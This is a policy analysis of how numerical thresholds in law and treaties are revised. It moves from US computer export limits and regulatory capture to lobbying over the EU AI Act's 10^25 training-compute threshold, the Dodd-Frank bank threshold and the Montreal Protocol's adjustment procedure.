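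A rigid treaty can also push a dissatisfied party to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each superpower 100 interceptors at each of two sites. The parties could amend it by agreement, and a 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. By the late 1990s the United States wanted a national defence, but Russia would not agree to the changes it sought. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left six months later.

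In the cluster example, the home government can withdraw from the treaty, which limits what foreign consent can achieve. With one idle cluster and a risk of 8, the government gains 7 by raising the cap, so it will leave if everything else the treaty provides, including restraint by its rival, is worth less than 7. Developers who expect it to leave will build, and each new idle cluster makes leaving more attractive. Withdrawal would end inspections and information exchanges as well as the cap.

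Political scientists have studied how states try to avoid this choice between rigidity and exit. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal predicted that states would make agreements more flexible when they were less certain about future conditions, or when they disagreed more about how to divide the gains. They expected agreements with more members to be less flexible, because renegotiating them is harder. By this reasoning, a compute treaty between two or three powers should be quite flexible. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal distinguished escape clauses, which let a member respond to a shock while the agreement stays the same, from provisions for renegotiating the agreement itself.

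Koremenos modelled renegotiation in a separate article of the same year, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. States that fear being locked into a bad bargain can agree to a limited term, learn how the agreement works and then renegotiate. Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years. Several governments without nuclear weapons had been unwilling to renounce them permanently before they knew what disadvantages the treaty would bring. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. If permanence had been required at the start, the treaty might have had fewer members or never been agreed, though nobody can check this, and the members may have extended it because it suited them.

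Using a treaty's flexibility has to carry a penalty, or governments will use it whenever the treaty is inconvenient. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in 2001, saying that an escape clause helps an agreement survive hard times provided that a government incurs a penalty for using it. Susanne Lohmann had proposed something similar for monetary policy in 1992, with an independent central bank that the government could overrule if it accepted a penalty.

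The cluster example suggests how large the penalty for raising the cap should be. If the officials responsible faced a penalty of 10, perhaps through a public vote they would rather avoid, they would raise the cap only for a risk below 5. Those are the cases in which the cluster was worth building. The penalty makes officials behave as though the developer's money were still unspent, but they can still raise the cap if research shows that the risk is small. It has to fall on the officials, because a penalty that wasted 10 of society's resources would cancel the benefit. No legislature could set the penalty so precisely, but the calculation gives a reason to increase it as companies invest more.

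A scheduled review can bring back the original problem. If a cap is due for revision in five years, a developer can build a cluster in the fourth year and present the idle hardware as a reason to raise the cap. The parties could guard against this by agreeing in advance that a review may consider new evidence about risk but not money that companies have already spent, though reviewers might still find it hard to ignore a finished data centre.

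## Computer export controls, a performance limit revised many times

American presidents were revising a limit on computing power thirty years before President Biden's order applied the first compute threshold to AI models. An American company needed a government licence to sell a computer faster than a set limit to a country such as China or Russia. The government wanted to keep potential adversaries from using American machines to design weapons, without blocking American firms' ordinary sales. Presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office.

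A licence requirement is somewhere between a cap and a trigger, because the government can refuse the licence. The US government seldom refused licences to export fast computers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Commerce Department approved 395 applications in the 1995 fiscal year and denied one.

### Measuring a computer's speed

The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS, the limit announced in 2002, would need about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations.

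By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was an outdated unit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that a computer's MTOPS figure depended mostly on the clock rate of its chips and ignored how quickly data moved between chips and memory. In 1997, experts from government, industry and universities had found that a delivered machine's performance could differ from its calculated figure by a factor of two.

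### Seven increases

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. It required no licences for sales to the first, mostly Western Europe and Japan, and practically banned sales to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq. The table covers the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. GAO's reports document the changes up to August 2000. Three Commerce Department notices confirm the August 2000 figure and document the later changes: the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Federal Register (2002) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

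| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers and, from 1998, for advance notice (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | about 200 | about 200 |
| In force in 1995 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000; notice from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000; notice from March 2001 |
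| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 in a new unit | 0.75 in a new unit |

The 1993 figure is an estimate, worked back from GAO's "nearly thousandfold".

The limit did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, and then presidents announced five increases in thirty months. Over the six years to January 2002, it rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military ones. Had it followed the common version of Moore's law, in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, it would have risen 16-fold. But the 1996 limit for military buyers, 2,000 MTOPS, was low. A Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already judged that nobody could control the spread of machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen the lower figure.

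### The waiting period

After the 1996 increase, exporters shipped fast computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded to concerns about such shipments in its defence act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997.

Section 1211 of that act required a company to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did so in writing, the company had to apply for a licence. The President could raise or lower the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report and wait. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on American security. The new figure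 did not need Congress's approval, so Congress could stop a change only by passing another law.

Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, warned that the ten-day notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons technology, doubted this because a Commerce official had testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counts 4,092 computers approved for tier 3 countries in the 21 months after the act, or more than 40 a week. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing cited GAO's finding that more than 10 percent of the notices led the government to demand a licence application.

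At first, a new notice level could not take effect until 180 days after the president reported it to Congress. Clinton reported the February 2000 increase on 15 February, so the new notice level had to wait until mid-August, and by then he had already announced the next one.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted a shorter wait. In April 2000 the House International Relations Committee voted 31 to 0 for a bill to shorten it, according to the U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* (2000). In the House debate of 17 May, printed in the Congressional Record as *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Ike Skelton, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, argued from Moore's law that the wait used up six of the 18 months in which computing power doubled. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that the rules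 treated Sony's PlayStation 2 as a supercomputer. Lofgren wanted the wait cut to 30 days, the review period for tanks and missiles, but the Republican leadership allowed a vote only on 60 days. The 60-day wait became law that October.

At Skelton's rate of progress, computers become about 26 percent faster for the same price in 180 days and 8 percent faster in 60. Neither delay is nearly long enough to explain why the limit did not change from 1996 to 1999. The wait was also a limited check because it applied only to the notice requirement. Clinton immediately raised the separate level above which sales needed a licence, for civilian buyers in July 1999 and for all tier 3 buyers in 2000 and 2001. Until the notice level rose too, a company selling a computer between the two levels needed a licence only if an agency objected.

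### Ordinary chips, foreign rivals and clusters

Officials set several of the new limits just above the speed of a computer they expected to become common within a year. In 1999 Intel forecast that by July 2000 a machine with four of its Pentium III Xeon chips would reach 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight would reach 12,251. The limits Clinton announced in July 1999 were 6,500 and 12,300. In August 2000 the administration expected an eight-chip machine to reach 26,000 MTOPS early the next year and set the limit at 28,000.

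This reasoning was partly sound. By October 1999, single chips from Motorola and AMD were faster than the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, and requiring a licence for a computer achieves little if the buyer can get the same speed from parts sold everywhere. But the method depended on manufacturers' forecasts of their own products. It also did not account for the purpose of the controls, since a computer is no less useful for designing weapons when more people own one.

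The administration had less evidence for its claim that foreign companies would take the sales. GAO found in 1998 that American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Only three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, and two of those said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. Japan also had its own export controls.

Clustering was a more serious problem, because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, and run them as one. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit Clinton chose the following year. GAO therefore concluded in 2000 that controlling single machines was ineffective. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the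 data by hand. The limit could still make a weapons programme slower and more laborious, even though it could not stop the programme from getting computing power.

### The industry's letter

Computer exporters pressed for broader changes as well as higher limits. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 said that exporters supported both the shorter wait and a bill that would have exempted almost any mass-market product from licensing. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. GAO traces the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to that letter.

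Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002. They also said that China was the key long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it unless the limit rose. President George W. Bush's report to Congress repeated the forecast and named ten companies as makers of these servers. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, for lack of software and customers.

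Commerce officials had not run the formal study of foreign supply described in their regulations. They told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. The department's records suggested little urgency. In 2001 it received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Six of the approved applications were for sales to China.

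The companies were probably right about the trend but too early. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000 when Bush acted alone, but its members agreed on 190,000 in December 2002. The officials updating the limit had too few staff and accepted a forecast from companies that stood to gain from it, though this episode alone does not prove regulatory capture.

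### The missing security analysis

GAO reviewed the reports to Congress on the increases from 1999 to 2002, and each time found that the administration had not properly assessed the effect on national security. The 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses of computers, although a study the administration relied on listed 172 at speeds up to the new limit. Defense officials said they had no resources to do their own review. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made the same criticism of the increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

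The gap mattered most in 2002, when the new limit was set at 190,000 MTOPS. The year before, a Department of Energy agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more, about a nineteenth of that limit, would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on what a buyer could do with the machines. By the Defense Department's figures, computers at or below the limit met 98 percent of its military computing needs.

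The State Department accepted that the 2002 report had shortcomings but replied that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. If so, a security analysis might not have changed the limit, but Congress would still have learned from it what the country was giving up and whether it needed other defences. The act required the three-part report but set no penalty for a poor one, so a new limit took effect after the waiting period whether or not the President had answered the questions.

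### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop here is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new formula is simpler:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, which suits many scientific and military calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had overstated the scientific ability of cheap chips by up to a factor of two because it counted the short operations they use for sound and pictures. Under the new limit of 0.75 WT, a company could freely sell a tier 3 buyer a non-vector machine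 with a peak of up to 2.5 teraflops, but a vector machine with a peak of only up to about 0.83 teraflops.

The new unit fixed a real fault, but it also made the size of the increase harder to see, because no single conversion links the two scales. Licensing figures in GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) give some idea of it. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit. The Defense Department answered that such machines were becoming obsolete, and that it was impractical to analyse every military use. GAO replied that a computer too old for the American government might still be useful to another country's military, and that the department had never asked Congress to drop the requirement for such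 an analysis.

The officials who wrote the 2006 rule also found outdated figures. One exempted computers up to 500 MTOPS from a special licensing review. It had exempted nothing since 1998, when the general control level rose from 260 to 2,000, but officials overlooked it in repeated updates. Another, for anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s. American companies had few lawful customers in the countries concerned, so they had little reason to ask for a change. A threshold that is easy to amend will still go out of date unless somebody is responsible for checking it or has something to gain from changing it.

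Later changes also depended on international agreement. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* describes another increase, which followed a June 2016 report. Bush's 2002 change, which he made alone, took effect only two months after he announced it, with no public comment period.

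### Selling machines and training models

Export controls governed the sale of machines, and some of the reasons for raising their limit do not apply to a limit on training. Buyers could get around a limit on each computer's speed by linking small computers, but a limit on training compute counts the operations on every machine in the run. Foreign competition is also a weaker argument against the EU's trigger, because foreign developers have to meet the same duties to sell their models in Europe.

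An export limit also loses its purpose once buyers can get equally fast machines without a licence. Proposed compute caps face a similar problem as powerful chips spread, so the American record is more relevant to caps than to triggers.

Lowering the export limit would have achieved less than lowering an AI training threshold can, because the government could not recall computers already exported, while a regulator that lowers a training threshold can reach models still on the market and every later training run. That may be one reason presidents used their power only to raise the limit, though the companies asking for higher limits were also better organised than anyone asking for lower ones. If a compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve, whoever updates it would need to lower it, which no president did in any of these revisions to the export limit.

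## Regulatory capture and the body that updates the number

The officials who raised the American export limit in 2002 relied on a forecast from companies that wanted the increase. Scholars differ widely on how much proof is needed to call that regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the theory of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit most from it. A company that stands to gain a million dollars from a rule will hire lobbyists, while a million people who each lose a dollar probably won't notice. Besides subsidies and higher prices, companies want rules that keep new competitors out.

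One of Stigler's tests concerned a numerical limit, the maximum weight each American state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Better roads are an engineering reason for a higher limit, but the other two factors reflect the interests of farmers and railways. Nobody could have told from a state's limit alone how much was due to engineering and how much to lobbying.

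Later writers made the theory less mechanical. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that officials weigh an industry's support against that of voters, so the industry seldom gets everything it wants. Others pointed out that regulators often depend on companies for information. James Kwak, a law professor, described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the industry because they admire its people or spend a lot of time with them.

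Kwak's essay appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book, thought that scholars diagnosed capture too freely. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an investigator must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict. The investigator must then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. A rule that companies happen to like does not meet this standard, and neither does unsuccessful lobbying.

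Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. Carpenter uses "corrosive capture" for industry pressure to weaken rules, as opposed to industry's use of rules against competitors. Lobbying to raise a compute threshold would normally be corrosive, because a higher threshold frees companies from duties.

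### The campaign for 10^26

European governments were arguing about rules for large AI models before the 10^25 threshold existed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for them. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against binding rules, with advice from Cédric O, a former French junior minister for digital affairs. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules but applied the heaviest only to models with systemic risk.

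France returned to the subject in a paper of 20 January 2025, which asked the European Commission to update the threshold and its accompanying criteria before the duties began on 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The paper also proposed extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant technology companies, to the whole AI industry. The French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral, which would benefit from lighter duties for developers and tougher competition rules for large American companies. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists Mistral's Large 2 among the models already above 10^25. Epoch AI put the model's training compute at about 2 × 10^25, well below a threshold of 10^26.

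By July, according to Bertuzzi, Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Microsoft had also asked for one, in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The German parliament's lobby register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent this three-page paper to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025. It was one of six papers on the AI Act that the subsidiary sent there in just over six months.

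Microsoft wanted the Commission to speed up its delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and caught less capable models than the law had intended. It also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, and to stop adding the compute used for a modification to the original model's total when deciding whether the modified model exceeded 10^25. Some of its reasoning had merit. A developer just below the threshold, for example, might skip a small safety modification to avoid crossing it.

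Microsoft conceded that a compute threshold can also miss capable models trained with little compute, but it proposed no lower threshold to catch them. In the long run it wanted capability tests to replace compute, a change that could extend the extra duties to some models and remove them from others. Its immediate requests about the threshold and the counting rules would all have reduced the number of models subject to those duties.

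Some supporters of a revision had no obvious commercial reason for it. Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who often warns about catastrophic risks from AI, favoured updating the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The AI Act already lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 at the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. In February 2026, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *AI View* (2026) described a delegated act on the threshold as "tentatively scheduled for 2026". In April, with no change yet promised, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

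The Commission does not appear to have acted since. The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the meeting covered industrial AI, self-driving vehicles, test schemes and the board's own rules, and does not mention the threshold. If the Commission adopted a new figure in December, the usual three-month objection period would keep it from taking effect until March 2027.

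### Whether the campaign amounts to capture

Microsoft's intent is clear because it put a number and a deadline in writing. The case against Mistral is weaker. It had something to gain and a friendly ministry, but no public document shows it asking for 10^26. The French and German governments are separate from the industry, and a government may help national companies because it believes that voters benefit. Microsoft's June paper also cannot have caused a French request made five months earlier, and the German ministry may have favoured a higher threshold before reading it.

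Defining the public interest is harder. One yardstick is the European Commission's statement that the threshold should continue to "single out the most advanced models", and by that standard 10^26 is reasonable. The European threshold began at about a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run, and 10^26 would be about a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. A regulator who only wanted to restore the original ratio would therefore choose the number that Microsoft requested.

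But if the public interest is to examine every model with dangerous capabilities, the same increase would work against it, because many models below 10^26 are now more capable than the best models of 2023. An investigator could reach either conclusion by choosing the standard after seeing who had asked for the change. The Commission's published aim is the fairer standard here, though the aim itself is open to criticism.

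The accusation doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard anyway, because the threshold has not moved. The Commission also rejected Microsoft's request on synthetic data in its July 2025 guidelines. It did set the indicative compute level for counting a model as general-purpose ten times higher than first proposed, but the reason it gave concerned academic and non-profit models, not companies.

### Telling a correction from a concession

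If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, outsiders couldn't tell from the new number alone whether the Commission was correcting an outdated figure or giving in to companies. They would have to look at how it reached its decision.

The size of the increase is one clue. The original ratio gives a reason to stop at 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^27, which is above every training run of publicly known size, would need some other justification.

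Another clue is how the Commission handles models below the new threshold. It can designate a dangerous model individually, so a higher threshold would be easier to defend if that power were ready for use. But according to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission's plan for 2026 postponed both further work on qualitative criteria for systemic risk and the rules for paying the scientific panel's experts. If the Commission raises the threshold first, companies will get immediate relief while the power meant to compensate for it stays undeveloped. A staff shortage could produce the same sequence, so it would justify suspicion of capture but not prove it.

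The Commission has also mentioned introducing additional thresholds. If the Act allows it to split the duties, it could keep a short notification duty at 10^25 and apply the full duties from 10^26. Companies' reactions would help show their motives, because a developer worried mainly about cost should welcome this arrangement, while one that wanted to avoid the regulator's attention would still object.

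A series of decisions is better evidence of capture than a single one, which is presumably why Carpenter and Moss include "consistently or repeatedly" in their definition. An updater that changes a number only when companies ask, and only in the direction they want, deserves more suspicion than one that has sometimes refused them. American presidents repeatedly raised the computer export limit and never lowered it. The Commission has no comparable record because it has never used its power.

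### Who gains if the number stays

Leaving a threshold alone can also benefit particular companies.

| Decision | Developers above 10^26 | Developers between 10^25 and 10^26 | Developers below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Full duties, shared by smaller rivals | Full duties | No extra duties unless designated |
| Raise to 10^26 | Full duties, but smaller rivals escape them | Released unless designated | No change |
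| Lower to 10^24 | Full duties, shared by more rivals | Full duties | Some acquire full duties |

The largest developers have full duties in every row, so they may prefer a threshold that burdens their smaller competitors too. If compliance cost €5 million a year, it would take 10% of a €50 million budget but 0.05% of a €10 billion one. This is Stigler's older kind of capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back newcomers. No public evidence shows that any large developer has lobbied to keep 10^25 for this reason, and Microsoft asked for the opposite. But a large company that says nothing about the threshold may still care where it is set.

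Developers of efficient models gain from delay in a different way. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker used "drift" to describe what happens when circumstances change the effect of a law that nobody amends. For example, the US Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour for well over a decade after 2009, while inflation reduced its value. Better algorithms similarly let developers build more capable models each year without reaching 10^25, so these companies need to lobby only if someone proposes lowering the number. Carpenter and Moss's standard is poorly suited to drift because an investigator may find no industry action to cite.

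An outdated threshold can also overload the regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or more than two for each member of that unit. At 10^26 the forecast falls to 24, or three people for every two models. Some of those models may be outside the law's reach, and older ones need little attention, so the workload is probably lighter. Still, if the staff spread their time evenly, developers of the most capable models would face less scrutiny under the lower threshold.

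The AI safety unit has grown only slightly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the unit in late September. The *Times* also found that budget limits and fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Governments can therefore weaken a rule by limiting the budget for implementing it, even if its threshold stays the same.

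### How American banks changed a fixed number

Lobbyists can still target a threshold that is written into a statute. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could raise that figure for a few of the requirements if a council of regulators recommended it, but only Congress could change it for the main ones on capital, liquidity and stress tests.

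Medium-sized banks spent years asking Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee in writing that banks like his posed no systemic risk and that the threshold should rise. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing towards the threshold. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the bill would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing.

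As with the European threshold, some people with no obvious stake also thought the number was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor then in charge of bank regulation, who opposed light supervision, suggested $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, came to think that $50 billion had been a mistake. Frank joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015, but he said he had reached that view earlier.

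The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In October 2019 its board relaxed many of them, over the dissent of one governor, Lael Brainard. Silicon Valley Bank grew into that range in 2021 and had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and Signature Bank failed that weekend.

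People still disagree about how much the higher threshold contributed. In a review that April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first and then its supervisors. He also found that the rules adopted after the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. He calculated that under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023.

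Defenders of the 2018 law replied that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems and had 31 unresolved findings against it. They added that the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so the bank might well have passed a test that was irrelevant to its actual circumstances. Both objections are fair, but neither addresses the liquidity shortfall. Most plausibly, the old rules would have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets or exposed its weakness sooner, though they might not have saved it.

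This case comes closer to capture than the European one, because the banks asked for a change, got it, and financial stability probably suffered. The case for capture rests mainly on the part of the increase above $100 billion, because Tarullo's figure of $100 billion had support from a regulator with nothing to gain and would have brought Silicon Valley Bank under the stricter rules from 2021. Lobbying changed the fixed number, but Congress left the Federal Reserve free to keep the old standards for banks above $100 billion, and the board chose to relax them.

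The votes in Congress were public, so anyone could see which legislators had supported the change. But the threshold was one item in a long bill that also helped community banks, which were popular in both parties. Some legislators may have accepted the $250 billion figure to get the rest. A delegated act changing the EU's compute threshold would be narrower and harder to trade for unrelated benefits, but far fewer people would be watching it.

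### Safeguards on the updater

Arnold and Bernardo, of the Institute for Law & AI but writing in their own names, designed their safeguards to prevent sudden changes, overreach and incompetence. They recommend a purpose clause, scheduled reviews, a competent updater, stated criteria and public notice. They do not discuss capture, and some of these safeguards would prevent it better than others.

A purpose clause limits how a regulator may update a threshold, and it can favor raising the threshold over lowering it, or the reverse. One of Arnold and Bernardo's sample clauses would tell the regulator to aim to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. A company could cite that clause to argue for a higher threshold, but a safety group could not cite it to argue for a lower one. The clause would therefore do more to protect companies from an overactive regulator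 than to protect the public from one that defers to companies. Legislators could address this by adding a matching duty to include models when evidence shows that they are dangerous.

Scheduled reviews are more useful against capture. When a law sets no dates, a review tends to happen because somebody asks for it, usually somebody who expects to gain. A fixed date gives universities and small campaign groups time to prepare their own evidence. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended regular reviews to the Commission, with continuing assessment by regulators and groups of experts. Arnold and Bernardo would also allow quick updates between reviews when necessary. Lobbyists could exploit that exception unless the law limited it to cases where there is new evidence of danger.

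Stated criteria help only if ignoring them has a consequence. Presidents had to send Congress a security analysis each time they raised the export notice level, but the new number took effect even if the analysis was poor. A law could instead make a new threshold lapse unless the body that sets it publishes the required assessment, including which models would no longer be covered and what they can do.

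To update the number competently, a body needs its own information as well as enough staff. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the AI Office relies mainly on private technical discussions with developers to secure compliance. These discussions may be the quickest way to learn how a model works, but they also create the conditions that Kwak described, because a few dozen officials will spend much of their time with engineers from the companies they regulate.

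Two bodies offer the AI Office other views. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel's independent experts advise it on matters including how to classify models. An advisory forum elected two chairs in November 2026, one for its commercial members and one for the rest. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended something similar in 1991. They argued that public interest groups should have the same access to information as the regulator and the industry, so that they could expose a private bargain between the two. The forum will work that way only if its non-commercial members can see the figures behind a proposed threshold. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can comment on draft guidance through a separate task force with the AI Office.

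Public notice makes a bad proposal visible, but it does not ensure that the responses are balanced. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. A four-week consultation on a new compute threshold would probably attract many more comments from companies and trade associations than from anyone else.

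Arnold and Bernardo also suggest letting individual companies apply for exemptions, much as the AI Act lets a developer contest the presumption about its own model. This is more precise than raising the threshold for everyone, but it means each company argues its case with the regulator in private. If the Commission published its reasons for each exemption, competitors and researchers could at least check whether it treated similar models alike.

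Outsiders know about Microsoft's request for 10^26 because German law requires lobbyists to file such papers in a public register. The EU's register records which laws a lobbyist is working on and roughly how much it spends, but does not require the papers themselves. The Commission could publish every submission it receives about the threshold, including those from governments, alongside its draft delegated act. Readers could then compare the Commission's reasons with what each company and ministry had asked for.

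## Treaties that let their parties revise a number by vote

The United States and Russia can change the 150-kiloton limit only if they both agree. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can change its limits by a two-thirds vote, and the change also binds the countries that voted against it. A treaty on AI training compute could use either arrangement. The most detailed draft so far is closer to the first, because it gives the United States and China each a veto.

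### How the ozone treaty lowers its limits

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each group of ozone-destroying chemicals a country may produce and consume. Chemicals in the same group do different amounts of damage, so each country calculates a weighted total:

L = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

L is the country's calculated level and m is the quantity of each chemical. The weight p is the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, meaning the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, once a common refrigerant. If members raise p, a country can exceed its limit even if its factories produce no more than before.

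Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets one procedure for changing both limits and weights. Members review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed change to all members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. Members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other members. The new figure normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and it binds all of them without ratification. The European Commission, by contrast, can change what counts towards its 10^25 threshold by rewriting its own guidelines.

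The procedure is quick for a treaty. Members adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The first set, adopted in London on 29 June 1990, also took effect after about eight months, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, members agreed to control additional chemicals, which required a formal amendment that governments had to ratify. The amendment took effect only in August 1992.

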